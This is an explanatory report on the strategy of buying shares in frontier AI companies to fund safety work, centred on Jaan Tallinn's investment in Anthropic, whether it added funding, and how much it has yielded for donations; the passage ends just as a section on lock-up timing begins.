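# Investing in frontier AI companies to fund AI safety work

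## What is the strategy, and who has followed it?

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have bought shares in frontier AI companies, intending to spend the gains on research, policy work and advocacy meant to reduce the risk. Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. The best-documented investor of this kind is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In a 2025 online discussion, he described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He was answering a critic, Remmelt Ellen, who had argued that Anthropic's founders acted in effect as moderate accelerationists, people who sped AI up while offering safety as the reason.

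Tallinn gave his main reason for alarm in April 2026 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. He said AI may become able to build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help, after which people could no longer switch it off. He compared humans in that future to the species humans have driven extinct.

Critics often ask him why, believing this, he puts money into AI at all. His answer in 2025 had three premises:

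- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. Had he stayed out, he thinks, venture capital firms would most likely have backed Anthropic from the start.
- The amount he gives away rises with his net worth.
- The world needs his giving more if AI moves faster.

The premise about fundraising depends on whether other people would have funded these companies had he not invested. The link between his fortune and his giving can be checked against the record of how much money has reached safety work and how soon an investor can spend it. The claim about speed raises a problem of timing, because if AI advances quickly, the money helps only if it arrives before the danger does.

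Someone could accept all three of Tallinn's premises and still object. Tallinn accepted as fair the criticism that he should judge the rule by what happens when everyone in a position like his follows it, not only by the effect of his own investment. His premises also do not cover what investing signals to others, which was a large part of why the computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

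### How an investor gets a stake

A private company raises money by selling new shares in funding rounds, usually named Series A, Series B and so on. The company and its investors agree on a price per share, and that price multiplied by the total number of shares gives the company's valuation. One investor, called the lead, usually negotiates the terms and often invests the most.

Each funding round creates new shares, so an earlier holder's percentage falls unless they buy more, which is called dilution. Anthropic raised $580 million in its Series B in 2022, and Singh, in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, puts the valuation at $3 billion. Assuming that the valuation includes the new money, the buyers got a little over 19% of the company, and an existing 10% stake shrank to about 8.1%. Singh gives a valuation of $461 million for the Series A a year earlier,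 so that stake still rose in value from about $46 million to about $242 million.

Non-voting shares give the holder a claim on a company's value but no vote in electing directors or approving major decisions. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which supplied most of the money in the Series B, bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO* reports that seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares from Anthropic alongside its stock market listing in November 2026.

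For someone who wants the gains from AI without speeding it up, it also matters a lot who sells the shares. A company gets money only from the shares it sells itself. Buying from an existing holder gives it no cash, although strong demand for old shares may let it sell new ones at a better price. Anthropic's listing involved both kinds of sale. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion that it can spend on building AI. Its seven founders sold a little over 23 million of their own shares, for roughly $1.9 billion at that price. Tallinn bought in at Anthropic's Series A, so his money went to the company.

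### Who invested, and when

Tallinn's first investment in frontier AI was in DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010. He missed the first round, but his fund invested in Series B and Series C and ended up, by his own account, with about 1% of the company. LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people and organisations, lists Horizons Ventures, a venture firm, and Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Scott Banister among the other early owners. Tallinn had also been a director of DeepMind, according to his profile at LCFI, a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence. Google bought the company in January 2014 for more than $400 million, a price at which a 1% stake would have been worth at least $4 million. The sale turned his stake into cash and ended whatever say he had as an owner.

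Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was leaving to start a company, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. On 28 May of that year, Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A led by Tallinn. The other investors included James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Tallinn told Semafor two years later that he had been glad to see a company focused on safety but worried that one more competitor meant "proliferation" and faster development.

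Singh reports that individuals dominated Anthropic's funding rounds for a short period early on, and that some of them were connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

| Date | Sale of shares | Amount | Valuation | Led by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Series A | $124 million | $461 million | Jaan Tallinn | Singh |
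| 2022 | Series B | $580 million | $3 billion | Sam Bankman-Fried | Singh |
| 2023 | Series C | $450 million | $4.5 billion | Spark Capital | Singh |
| Late 2023 | Series D | over $750 million | about $18 billion | Menlo Ventures | Singh |
| Early 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | over $60 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Singh |
| Late 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | Iconiq | Singh |
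| Early 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue | Singh |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, among others | Singh; Financial Express |
| November 2026 | Listing and private placement | over $107 billion, founders' sales included | about $1.5 trillion | n/a | WGCU |

Bankman-Fried, then the chief executive of FTX, led the Series B. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again in that round, as Anthropic announced at the time, and Caroline Ellison joined them. FTX then collapsed, and its bankruptcy proceedings disposed of Bankman-Fried's Anthropic shares, so he could not give away the gains, whatever he had meant to do with them.

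In 2023, Spark Capital became the first venture capital firm to lead a funding round for Anthropic. Later rounds grew so quickly that Series A and Series B, which together raised $704 million, account for only about 0.6% of the roughly $113 billion raised in rounds A to H. So if safety-minded investors affected whether Anthropic got going, they did so in 2021 and 2022, when a few hundred million dollars was most of what the company had.

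It is harder to say how many of these people were following the strategy. Tallinn has said that his policy parallels those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded that campaigns for limits on AI. But being named in a funding announcement is not evidence that an investor had the same intention. The strategy involves both investing in AI companies and donating to safety work, and for investors such as McClave and Schmidt, the announcements show only the investment.

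### Three reasons for buying in

Tallinn's 2025 formula is about earning money to give away. It works only if the shares rise in value and the investor sells them and donates the proceeds. The investor needs no influence over the company, so non-voting shares would work. Shares bought from an existing shareholder would work too, even though the company would receive none of the money.

Another reason to invest is displacement, which means taking a place in a funding round that another investor would have filled. Tallinn gave this reason to Semafor in 2023: "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care." In ERR News' *WSJ*, an Estonian summary of a Wall Street Journal profile from September 2026, his friends and colleagues say he believes that an investor less concerned about safety might have taken his place at Anthropic. Displacement could do good even if the shares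 later became worthless, but only if a company behaves differently depending on who owns it. Tallinn has suggested one way that might have happened at Anthropic. As he understood it, the founders did not want venture capitalists' appetite for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. His account concerns the first couple of years, and venture firms were leading the rounds by 2023.

Another reason to invest is voice, the hope of influencing decisions from inside. In an earlier interview on Manifold, apparently from 2024, Tallinn said he cited both voice and displacement when people asked why he invests in something he fears. Voice can come from votes, a board seat, or just access to executives. Ordinary investors get it too. Anthropic said that Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, had joined its board in connection with the Series C. Tallinn chose not to take a board seat at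 Anthropic because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at bodies such as the Future of Life Institute. He instead argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted to represent his worries.

People often treat these reasons as one, as Tallinn sometimes does himself, but in practice they conflict. He said in the same 2024 interview that his main constraint was to avoid accelerating the companies, and that he therefore always stayed a small investor. A small stake limits the harm if the company needed the money. It also limits the gains, how much money from careless investors it can displace, and how much attention executives will give the investor. "Small investor" describes his role at DeepMind, where he held about 1%, better than his role at Anthropic, where he led the first round. Anthropic's announcement did not break the $124 million down by investor, so it is unclear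 how much he invested.

Tallinn's emphasis has also changed over time. In 2023 and 2024 he explained his investments by displacement and voice, and in 2025 by what he could do with the proceeds. These reasons are compatible, but he had already told Semafor in 2023 that "Plan A failed", and earning to give is the reason that best survives such a failure, since it requires only that the company's shares go up. Whether the strategy worked depends on which reason is being judged, because a rise in Anthropic's share price is good evidence that the investment earned money and almost none that it changed the company's conduct.

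This strategy differs from backing start-ups that sell safety tools, such as software for testing models or explaining their answers. Those products are themselves meant to make AI safer, so an investor who loses the whole stake may still have done some good. A frontier AI company's product is, in the investor's own view, part of the danger, and the donations have to make up for it. Tallinn has also funded safety research inside a company without buying shares for the purpose. Fortune (2020) reported on his donation to Faculty, a British AI company, whose chief executive, Marc Warner, said the money had helped it hire several experts in AI safety. Faculty's programme covered fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability, so the gift paid directly for the kind of work that an invest-and-donate investor hopes to fund later from gains.

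In 2021 Anthropic was close to the border between the two kinds of company. It called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said it would use the Series A for research towards large-scale AI systems that were steerable, interpretable and robust. The plan included building such systems, which required a great deal of computing power from the start. Based on the company's description, an investor could have seen the shares as a stake in safety research, with the later donations as a bonus, but would have ended up owning part of a frontier AI company whose Claude models now compete closely with OpenAI's.

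## Would the companies have been funded anyway?

Tallinn says he did not speed Anthropic up, because it would have raised the money without him. His claim concerns a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had he not invested, and it has four parts:

- Anthropic would still have existed.
- It would have raised as much money.
- It would have raised the money as soon.
- It would have hired people who were as good.

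An investment's additionality is the share of it that the company would not have raised otherwise. If someone invests $50 million in a company that could have raised $40 million of it elsewhere, the company gets an extra $10 million, so the additionality is 20%. Most people who invest for social reasons want high additionality, but an investor who fears the company's product wants it to be zero. The higher it is, the more good the investor's later donations have to do to offset the extra funding.

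Whether the companies would have been funded anyway also depends on how many investors stay out. Tallinn mostly defends his own decision to invest, and Anthropic could have done without one investor fairly easily. His critic Remmelt Ellen asks what would have happened if everyone worried about AI had refused, which would have left a much larger funding gap.

### Could Anthropic have raised the money elsewhere in 2021?

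The claim that Anthropic would have existed without Tallinn's money is the easiest to accept, because Dario Amodei's plan came first. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) reports that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined Amodei and his sister Daniela by June 2021. They would very likely have started something, though perhaps smaller.

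Tallinn said in 2025 that the founders would "certainly" have found the same level of funding, perhaps at a better valuation. A better valuation would have let them sell a smaller share of the company for the same $124 million. If, as he says, they avoided venture capitalists to limit the pressure to make a profit, they may have accepted a lower valuation in return for more freedom.

That is hard to check against the price they got, because published Series A valuations differ. Singh gives $461 million, and Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million. If these valuations include the new money, the buyers got about 27% of the company at the lower figure and about 20% at the higher one. Äripäev adds that the size of Tallinn's stake after the round is not public, so outsiders can't work out how large a gap he would have left.

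Accounts published in 2026 make it harder to believe that venture firms were waiting to fund Anthropic. Anj Midha, one of its first investors, says that 21 of 22 venture firms turned it down, according to the page for his podcast interview, 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). A Taiwanese news report of his account, 鉅亨網's *Anthropic估值4年暴增380倍！公司如何被21家創投拒絕到上看8000億美元？*, adds that the founders first sought $500 million and cut the target to $100 million when investors would not commit. Most of the firms liked the direction but wanted proof, and some asked what GPT-3 was, the OpenAI language model that several of the founders had helped build.

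Other accounts agree that venture firms were reluctant, and they give several reasons:

- Anthropic had no public product and no revenue, and investors did not yet find AI exciting, as Daniela Amodei recalls in Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026).
- Its unusual structure and its focus on safety over sales made it look like a bad bet, according to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*.
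- It needed a great deal of capital, which put off some established firms, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO is a win for venture*.
- Most of the industry doubted that AI would keep improving as developers added data and computing power, according to a16z's *Anjney Midha*, a profile by the venture firm where Midha used to work.

These accounts have weaknesses. They date from about five years later, when Anthropic was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and a story of early rejection made both the company and its early backers look good. Midha put nearly all the money he could free up into the first round, so his story is partly about his own good judgement. Tallinn has the opposite interest, since his defence is strongest if the money was easy to find. And even with 21 refusals out of 22, one firm did not refuse, and a round needs only a few willing investors.

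Tallinn's and Midha's versions also conflict. If the founders wanted to keep venture capital at a distance, it is odd that they approached 22 venture firms. Perhaps they would take venture money only on terms that protected their control. Newcomer reports that Anthropic later told investors it wanted to keep every venture firm below 2% of the company, so that no single investor had outsized control. In that case, Tallinn could be right that some company with these founders would have found venture money in 2021, but it might have been a more conventional company, with a product plan and investors on the board. That would support his other reason for investing, displacement, but not the claim that his investment made no difference.

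Other rich individuals might have filled a gap too. James McClave and Eric Schmidt took part in the Series A, and Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced* mentions a report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was an early investor in Anthropic. Forbes writes that Dario Amodei "quickly drummed up" $1.1 billion from billionaires, which fits Tallinn's description of a founder who had no trouble raising money. That total is well above the $704 million Anthropic announced for its Series A and Series B together, but close to the sum of those rounds and the $450 million Series C, so it probably covers a longer period.

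If Tallinn alone had stayed out, the founders could quite plausibly have replaced him. It would have been much harder to replace everyone connected with effective altruism or worried about AI, because that group includes Sam Bankman-Fried. Without FTX's $500 million, Anthropic's first two rounds would have raised $204 million instead of $704 million, unless someone else had stepped in. So the best evidence that safety-minded investors provided money Anthropic would not otherwise have raised comes from the 2022 round, and Tallinn's part in that round was small.

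Ellen made the argument about the whole group in his exchange with Tallinn. He thought Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and that it could have lost much of its wider support if the safety community had turned against it. He would have preferred the community to coordinate against helping to start another such company. He admitted that this would have alienated the founders, and that the community would have lost its influence over them as well as the financial gains. After Tallinn replied, Ellen conceded that venture firms were probably interested enough to have invested a few hundred million dollars, even a year before ChatGPT. Given what Midha and others have since said, he may have conceded too much.

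### Would the money have come as soon, and the staff too?

Money that arrives two years late can matter a lot in a fast-moving field, even if the total ends up the same. Anthropic announced its Series A in May 2021. Menlo Ventures made a small first investment in early 2023, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Spark Capital led the Series C that May. If Anthropic had needed a venture firm to lead a round, and none would have done so before 2023, the delay would have been about two years. That is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that no other individual would have led a round and that the founders would not have changed their terms to suit a venture firm.

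Venture investors were hesitant to back Anthropic even after ChatGPT's release. Mint reports that Menlo found the company too young for its growth fund and too expensive for its venture fund, but invested a small amount because it wanted a position in AI. At Spark, Yasmin Razavi wrote two long memos to persuade her partners, and she told Forbes that the cheque was the largest in the firm's history. According to Singh, several other venture firms were more focused on OpenAI at the time.

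Forbes writes that the billionaires' initial funding was enough for an early version of Claude, but far short of what Anthropic needed to train it to compete with ChatGPT. If Anthropic had started later, the first Claude would therefore have come later too. It is less clear whether Anthropic would be weaker today, because it could have copied what others had already learned.

Tallinn conceded only that it was plausible, though he was not sure, that pointing to "aligned" investors, who shared the founders' concern about safety, had helped Anthropic's early recruiting. The investors cannot explain why the core team joined, since it had already left OpenAI. But Anthropic was still small, and it had grown to around 40 people by its Series B in 2022. Dario Amodei also publicized the investors' support, saying in the Series A announcement that he was thrilled to work with "investors that support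 us in this mission".

A researcher who was afraid of AI and unsure about joining a company that builds it might have taken Tallinn's involvement as a good sign. Nobody seems to have asked Anthropic's early employees whether it affected them. If it did, Tallinn made a difference that another investor could not have made, even if others would have supplied the same money.

### What happened to other companies founded by people who left OpenAI?

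Tallinn supported his claim by pointing out that venture firms had funded several other companies started by former OpenAI employees, but the large sums came later. Former OpenAI researchers started Covariant in 2017 to write software for warehouse robots, and in July 2021 it announced an $80 million Series C led by Index Ventures. Adept, whose co-founder David Luan had been OpenAI's vice-president of engineering, announced a $65 million round led by Greylock and Addition in April 2022.

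Venture firms backed people from OpenAI at Covariant and Adept before ChatGPT. But Covariant had spent about four years building a business by then, and Adept raised roughly half of what Anthropic raised in its Series A. Both also had a clearer idea of what they would sell. These cases are reasonable evidence that Anthropic's founders could have raised tens of millions of dollars from venture firms in 2021, but weaker evidence that they could have raised $124 million for research with no product in view, or $580 million a year later.

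The sums were much larger after ChatGPT. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in September 2024 without a product. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. People leaving Anthropic have benefited too. *Ex-Anthropic Researchers Are Raising Capital For New Startup at $1 Billion Valuation* (Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi) reports that the founders of Mirendil were in talks to raise $175 million, more than Anthropic's whole Series A.

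These later rounds are very weak evidence about 2021, because investors changed their minds after watching ChatGPT find a huge audience and Anthropic's valuation climb. Sequoia, for example, passed on Anthropic at lower prices and first invested in early 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook*. Its earlier refusals are evidence that Anthropic could not always raise money as easily as it did in 2026, when Sequoia invested $3 billion.

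### Where does the displaced money go?

Tallinn invested in Anthropic to displace careless investors. If he is right that a venture firm would have taken his place, that firm still has its money and may put it into another AI company, possibly one that takes less care than Anthropic.

Tallinn also cannot claim in full both the benefit of keeping careless money out and the benefit of giving Anthropic extra money. At least when the size of the round is fixed, each dollar he invested either displaced a dollar from a venture firm that was ready to invest or gave Anthropic money it would not otherwise have had. So the more seriously one takes Midha's 21 refusals as evidence that other investors were unwilling, the less careless money Tallinn can have kept out.

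A little algebra shows how much the destination matters. Let *a* be the additionality of an investment in any frontier AI company. Let *r* be the share of displaced money that moves to another frontier AI company. For each dollar invested, *a* is extra money for the first company, and the other (1 − *a*) displaces someone. Of that, *r*(1 − *a*) goes to a second company, where the same thing happens again. Adding up all the steps gives the total extra money for frontier AI companies per dollar invested:

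*a* / (1 − *r*(1 − *a*))

If additionality (*a*) is 10% and displaced investors always leave the field, so that *r* is zero, frontier companies together gain 10 cents for each dollar invested. They gain about 18 cents if half the displaced money stays in the field, and about 53 cents if 90% stays. If all of it stays, they gain the full dollar, because the money keeps moving until it reaches a company that could not otherwise have raised it. The formula is crude, since *a* and *r* would differ from company to company, but it shows that an investor can estimate the effect on one company fairly accurately and still badly misjudge the effect on the field.

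Nobody has measured *r*, but Anthropic's investors offer some clues. Several have also funded other AI developers, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, which republishes a Reuters list. Iconiq has invested in OpenAI and Salesforce Ventures in Cohere, and Eric Schmidt has funded a company started by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If investors like these had missed out on Anthropic, they would already have had other AI companies in mind. They could also have waited for Anthropic's next round. Iconiq, for example, turned down the Series E, regretted it within two months and then led the Series F.

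Other money probably would have left AI if it had been shut out of a round. Menlo raised $750 million through a special-purpose vehicle, a pool of money from outside investors for a particular deal, to invest more in Anthropic than its existing fund allowed. If the round had had no room for Menlo, those investors would have kept their cash, and some of it might have gone into property or government bonds. In 2021 *r* was probably lower than it is now, because there were fewer frontier AI companies to choose from and most venture firms were not looking for one.

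### What does finance research say about replaceable investors?

*The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (Green and Roth, 2025) studies a similar problem for people who want their investments to do good. It models what happens when investors compete to own socially valuable assets, and concludes that the most common social-investing strategies have less impact and lower financial returns than some alternatives.

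Competition matters because commercial investors react to what social investors do. Suppose two useful companies each need $10 million. One is profitable enough for a commercial investor to back it, and the other falls just short. If a social investor picks the profitable one, they own a good company, but the commercial investor would have funded it anyway and now has $10 million to spend elsewhere. If they pick the other, that company exists when it otherwise would not have. Competition among social investors can also raise the price of the obviously good companies, so the less obvious choice may be cheaper.

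Someone who wants to profit from a company without helping it should instead pick companies that commercial investors would certainly fund, and avoid borderline cases. Anthropic seems to have been a borderline case in 2021, at least for most venture firms.

Green and Roth also find that a company can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value, possibly because profit attracts commercial money. Anthropic's early investors may have had a similar effect. They paid for the research and the first version of Claude, which gave later investors something to judge. If their money attracted other investors' money, the additionality of the early rounds could even be above 100%. The same could be true of a lead investor whose name persuades others to join.

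Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, come closer to supporting Tallinn. They ask whether investors can change companies by selling shares in those they think harmful. Selling takes no cash from the company, so it can hurt the company only indirectly. If enough people refuse to hold the shares, the price falls until others are willing to buy them. The lower price raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it has to offer investors, and some projects are then no longer worth doing.

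The size of this effect in their model depends on how much capital belongs to people who refuse to hold the shares, how large a part of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. A textbook portfolio model with two groups of stocks has the same ingredients, and gives this approximate rise in the cost of capital:

*P* × *d* × *s* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

*P* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares in general, *d* is the part of the market that some investors avoid, *s* is the share of capital held by those investors, and *ρ* is the correlation between the returns of the avoided companies and those of the rest of the market. Berk and van Binsbergen put socially conscious capital at under 2% of US stock market wealth and the targeted companies at about a quarter of all firms, and they find a very high correlation. With *s* at 2%, *d* at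 25%, and illustrative values of 6% for *P* and 0.93 for *ρ*, the formula gives about 0.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Their baseline estimate is 0.44 basis points.

At that size, a project that used to need a 10% return would need 10.0044%. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* reports that an earlier version of the research used a trade group's much higher estimate of socially conscious capital and still found an effect of only 0.08 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Setting *s* to 80% in the textbook formula raises the required return by about 0.8 percentage points, which could change some decisions. Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at companies entering or leaving the index that the largest social index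 fund tracks, and found little effect on share prices.

The same reasoning applies to buying. If selling a listed share barely hurts a company, buying one barely helps it. But several of the assumptions fail for a small private round like Anthropic's Series A:

- **The shares already exist.** In the Series A they were new, so the money went to Anthropic.
- **Other buyers need little persuading.** Large portfolios of listed shares are close substitutes, so a tiny discount is enough to make someone switch. In 2021 most venture firms seem to have doubted that Anthropic would work at all, and a small discount would not have changed that.
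- **The effect is gradual.** A slightly higher cost of capital makes a large company drop a few marginal projects. A start-up that cannot close its round may have to train a much smaller model.
- **There are many buyers.** A private round depends on a few people, and often on one lead investor.

When 2% of capital stays away, *s*/(1 − *s*) is about 0.02. When 21 of 22 equally rich investors stay away, it is 21, about a thousand times as much. The difference shows how far 2021 was from the market that the research describes, although the formula is not meant for the second case and the venture firms were not boycotting anybody.

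Berk and van Binsbergen make a similar distinction. They think that funding a new project directly can have much more impact when ordinary investors would not expect the project to pay for itself. Refusing to fund a project that looks profitable achieves little, because plenty of others will fund it. Whether others would have funded Anthropic depends on what they believed in 2021, not on the fact that it later became one of the most profitable investments ever. Most of the venture firms that Midha describes did not believe in it at the time.

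### How does additionality vary by type of purchase?

| Purchase | Who receives the money | Who would buy instead | Likely additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early private round | The company | A few believers, or nobody | Very uncertain, possibly above 100% |
| Late private round | The company | Many funds and technology companies | Low for a small investor |
| Shares from an existing holder | The seller | Other funds and wealthy individuals | Close to zero |
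| Listed share on an exchange | The seller | Almost anyone | Close to zero |

These are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured additionality for a frontier AI company. The case for a low figure in late rounds is that many other investors could have supplied the money. More than 300 investors have backed Anthropic, according to PitchBook data that Singh cites. An investor who put $10 million into the $65 billion Series H supplied about 0.015% of it, and others could easily have supplied that amount. But few others could have replaced the largest backers, Amazon and Google. KSL lists at least $13 billion from Amazon and up to $40 billion committed by Google, and both also supply the computing power that Anthropic runs on.

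When FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares, the buyers paid the estate. Anthropic had already received FTX's money in 2022. Such a purchase can still help a company a little. Early investors and employees are more willing to accept shares if they expect to be able to sell them later, so an active market in existing shares makes it easier for the company to raise money and hire.

The November 2026 listing falls between these types, since people who bought new shares at $83 gave money to Anthropic. But the price closed 17% higher on the first day, at $97.17, which suggests that many more people wanted shares at $83 than could get them. If someone had declined an allocation, it would almost certainly have gone to another buyer. Anyone who bought on the exchange that afternoon paid an existing shareholder.

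One participant in the online discussion *Ethical AI investments?* estimated the effect of selling listed shares. They assumed, generously in their view, that selling $300,000 of Microsoft stock would lower the price by one cent for a month. They then guessed that a fall in the price from $300 to $100 would raise Microsoft's borrowing costs from 2% to 4%. On $60 billion of debt, a one-cent fall would then cost Microsoft $60,000 over a year, or $5,000 over a month. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending goes to AI, the sale would cut AI spending by about $500.

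That is less than 0.2% of the value of the shares. The participant admitted that nearly every step is a guess, and someone else pointed out that Microsoft might spend most of an extra dollar on AI rather than a tenth of it. Even if the whole $5,000 went to AI, the effect would be under 2%. Buying a dollar's worth of shares also cannot be worth more than a dollar to the company, because otherwise the company would gain by buying its own shares until the effect disappeared.

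Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, suggested a simpler test in March 2023. He wrote that a worried person should not invest in an AI company if it "could plausibly be funding constrained." He reasoned that money normally lets such a company do more, and so speeds AI up. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which had so much cash that their share price hardly affected what they could spend.

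Mowshowitz's test is stricter than Tallinn's. Tallinn asks what would most likely have happened without him, so a 70% chance that venture firms would have funded the company anyway might satisfy him. Mowshowitz's wording rules out an investment whenever a shortage of money is a realistic possibility, which puts the burden of proof on the investor. This makes sense if speeding up AI could do very great harm, and it guards against investors persuading themselves that a profitable investment is harmless.

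By that standard, Tallinn should not have joined the Series A, even if he was probably right that someone else would have invested. Microsoft shares easily met the standard in 2023, although other people objected at the time that large technology companies were laying off staff and seemed to have less cash than before. Anthropic's shares are a harder case now. The company has plenty of cash from its listing but has also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. If investors lost interest, it could run short of money fairly quickly.

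## How much money has it produced for safety work, and when can it be spent?

Tallinn's shares in Anthropic were worth about $15.6 billion at the listing price in November 2026, but they have not yet visibly paid for much safety work. Over the years he has given roughly $170 million to AI safety, probably almost all of it from other money. He could not sell the shares on a stock market before the listing, and a lock-up still bars earlier shareholders like him from selling for a period afterward.

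### What is the stake worth?

The best-known estimates come from Forbes. According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, Forbes estimates that Tallinn invested about $60 million in Anthropic over two rounds through his investment firm, Metaplanet, and now owns about 1.15% of the company, a stake worth 260 times what he paid. Tallinn has not disclosed the stake, and Mint, citing CNBC, notes that its value depends on dilution and on whether he sold any shares.

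At a $1.5 trillion valuation, 1.15% of Anthropic would be worth $17.25 billion rather than $15.6 billion, because the percentage and the valuation are based on different share counts. At $83 each, $15.6 billion is about 188 million shares. If those are 1.15% of the company, Anthropic has about 16.3 billion shares, but $1.5 trillion divided by $83 is about 18.1 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes the $1.5 trillion as a fully diluted valuation, which normally includes shares that have not been issued yet, such as those that staff can still claim.

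The smaller count matches the lock-up schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which takes its figures from the prospectus. The restricted shares in that schedule add up to about 15.5 billion, and the 825 million shares that Anthropic first planned to offer bring the total to 16.3 billion. On the larger count, Tallinn owns about 1.04% of Anthropic, but his 188 million shares are worth the same on either count.

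Convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, also complicate the count. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's stake in April included $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in non-voting shares. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, recommends treating Anthropic's notes as already converted when counting shares.

Old share prices give a rough check on Forbes' estimates. Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists $2.57 a share for the Series A and $11.23 for the Series B. Forge lists $589.01 for the Series H in May 2026. The later price of $83 came at a higher valuation, which implies that Anthropic split each old share into about ten. In today's shares, Tallinn would have paid about 26 cents in the Series A and $1.12 in the Series B. If he never sold any, $60 million would have bought 188 million shares if about $45 million went into the Series A and $15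 million into the Series B. He would then have provided a little over a third of the Series A, which is believable for a lead investor.

Most of his gain therefore comes from the Series A. A dollar invested in that round was worth about $324 at the listing price, compared with about $74 for a dollar invested in the Series B less than a year later.

Jaan Tallinn's 188 million Anthropic shares lost about $2.7 billion in value on the first day of trading, when the price fell from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close. In 2024, Äripäev estimated his whole fortune at €474 million. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) put it at €15.5 billion based on the listing price, and its *Anthropicu aktsia avanes 30% tõusuga* (2026) put it at about €17.9 billion on the first day of trading. A $1 change in the share price now changes the value of his stake by about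 $188 million, which is more than he has given to AI safety in his life.

### How much has he given, and from what?

The Wall Street Journal arrived at the $170 million figure in September 2026 by counting Tallinn's own published list of donations, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*. CzechCrunch gives a lower figure, about $150 million, for a wider set of causes that includes biological threats, so both totals are approximate. The $170 million is about 1.1% of what his Anthropic shares were worth when the company listed.

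Jaan Tallinn reported that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, plus $2 million for administration and software. He had promised to give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. That price was $2,100, so his minimum was $42 million.

He made that promise in 2020, before Anthropic existed. It covered five years of giving, and he would have owed the $42 million even if Anthropic had gone bankrupt in 2023. Tying the amount to ether suggests that he expected to pay at least partly from cryptocurrency, and he had already made money from Skype and DeepMind. He has not published a breakdown of which assets paid for which grants, but nobody has reported a sale of his Anthropic shares, and those other sources seem enough to explain his giving.

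Tallinn's stake in Anthropic may still have affected his giving indirectly. A donor who expects billions later can afford to give away more of what he has now, and Tallinn gave $9 million more in 2024 than he had promised. But he could instead have donated the $60 million he invested in 2021 and 2022. That is more than all his grants for 2024, and the field was much smaller then.

The five-year pledge has ended, but Tallinn said he would keep giving. By spring 2025 he had made over $4 million in new grants and pledged at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money. When asked whether he had an "end game" plan for his giving, he said no. He was unsure how soon transformative AI would come, and added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on."

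Rauno Miljand, who runs Metaplanet with him, told the Wall Street Journal that he has been trying to work out how to use the Anthropic proceeds for humanity's benefit. As of the listing, Tallinn had not announced a plan. He has stated an intention and has a long record of giving, but there is no public sign that he has legally committed the shares to safety work or charity.

### Why does the money take so long to arrive?

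Tallinn bought his first Anthropic shares in May 2021 and may not be free to sell all of them until November 2027.

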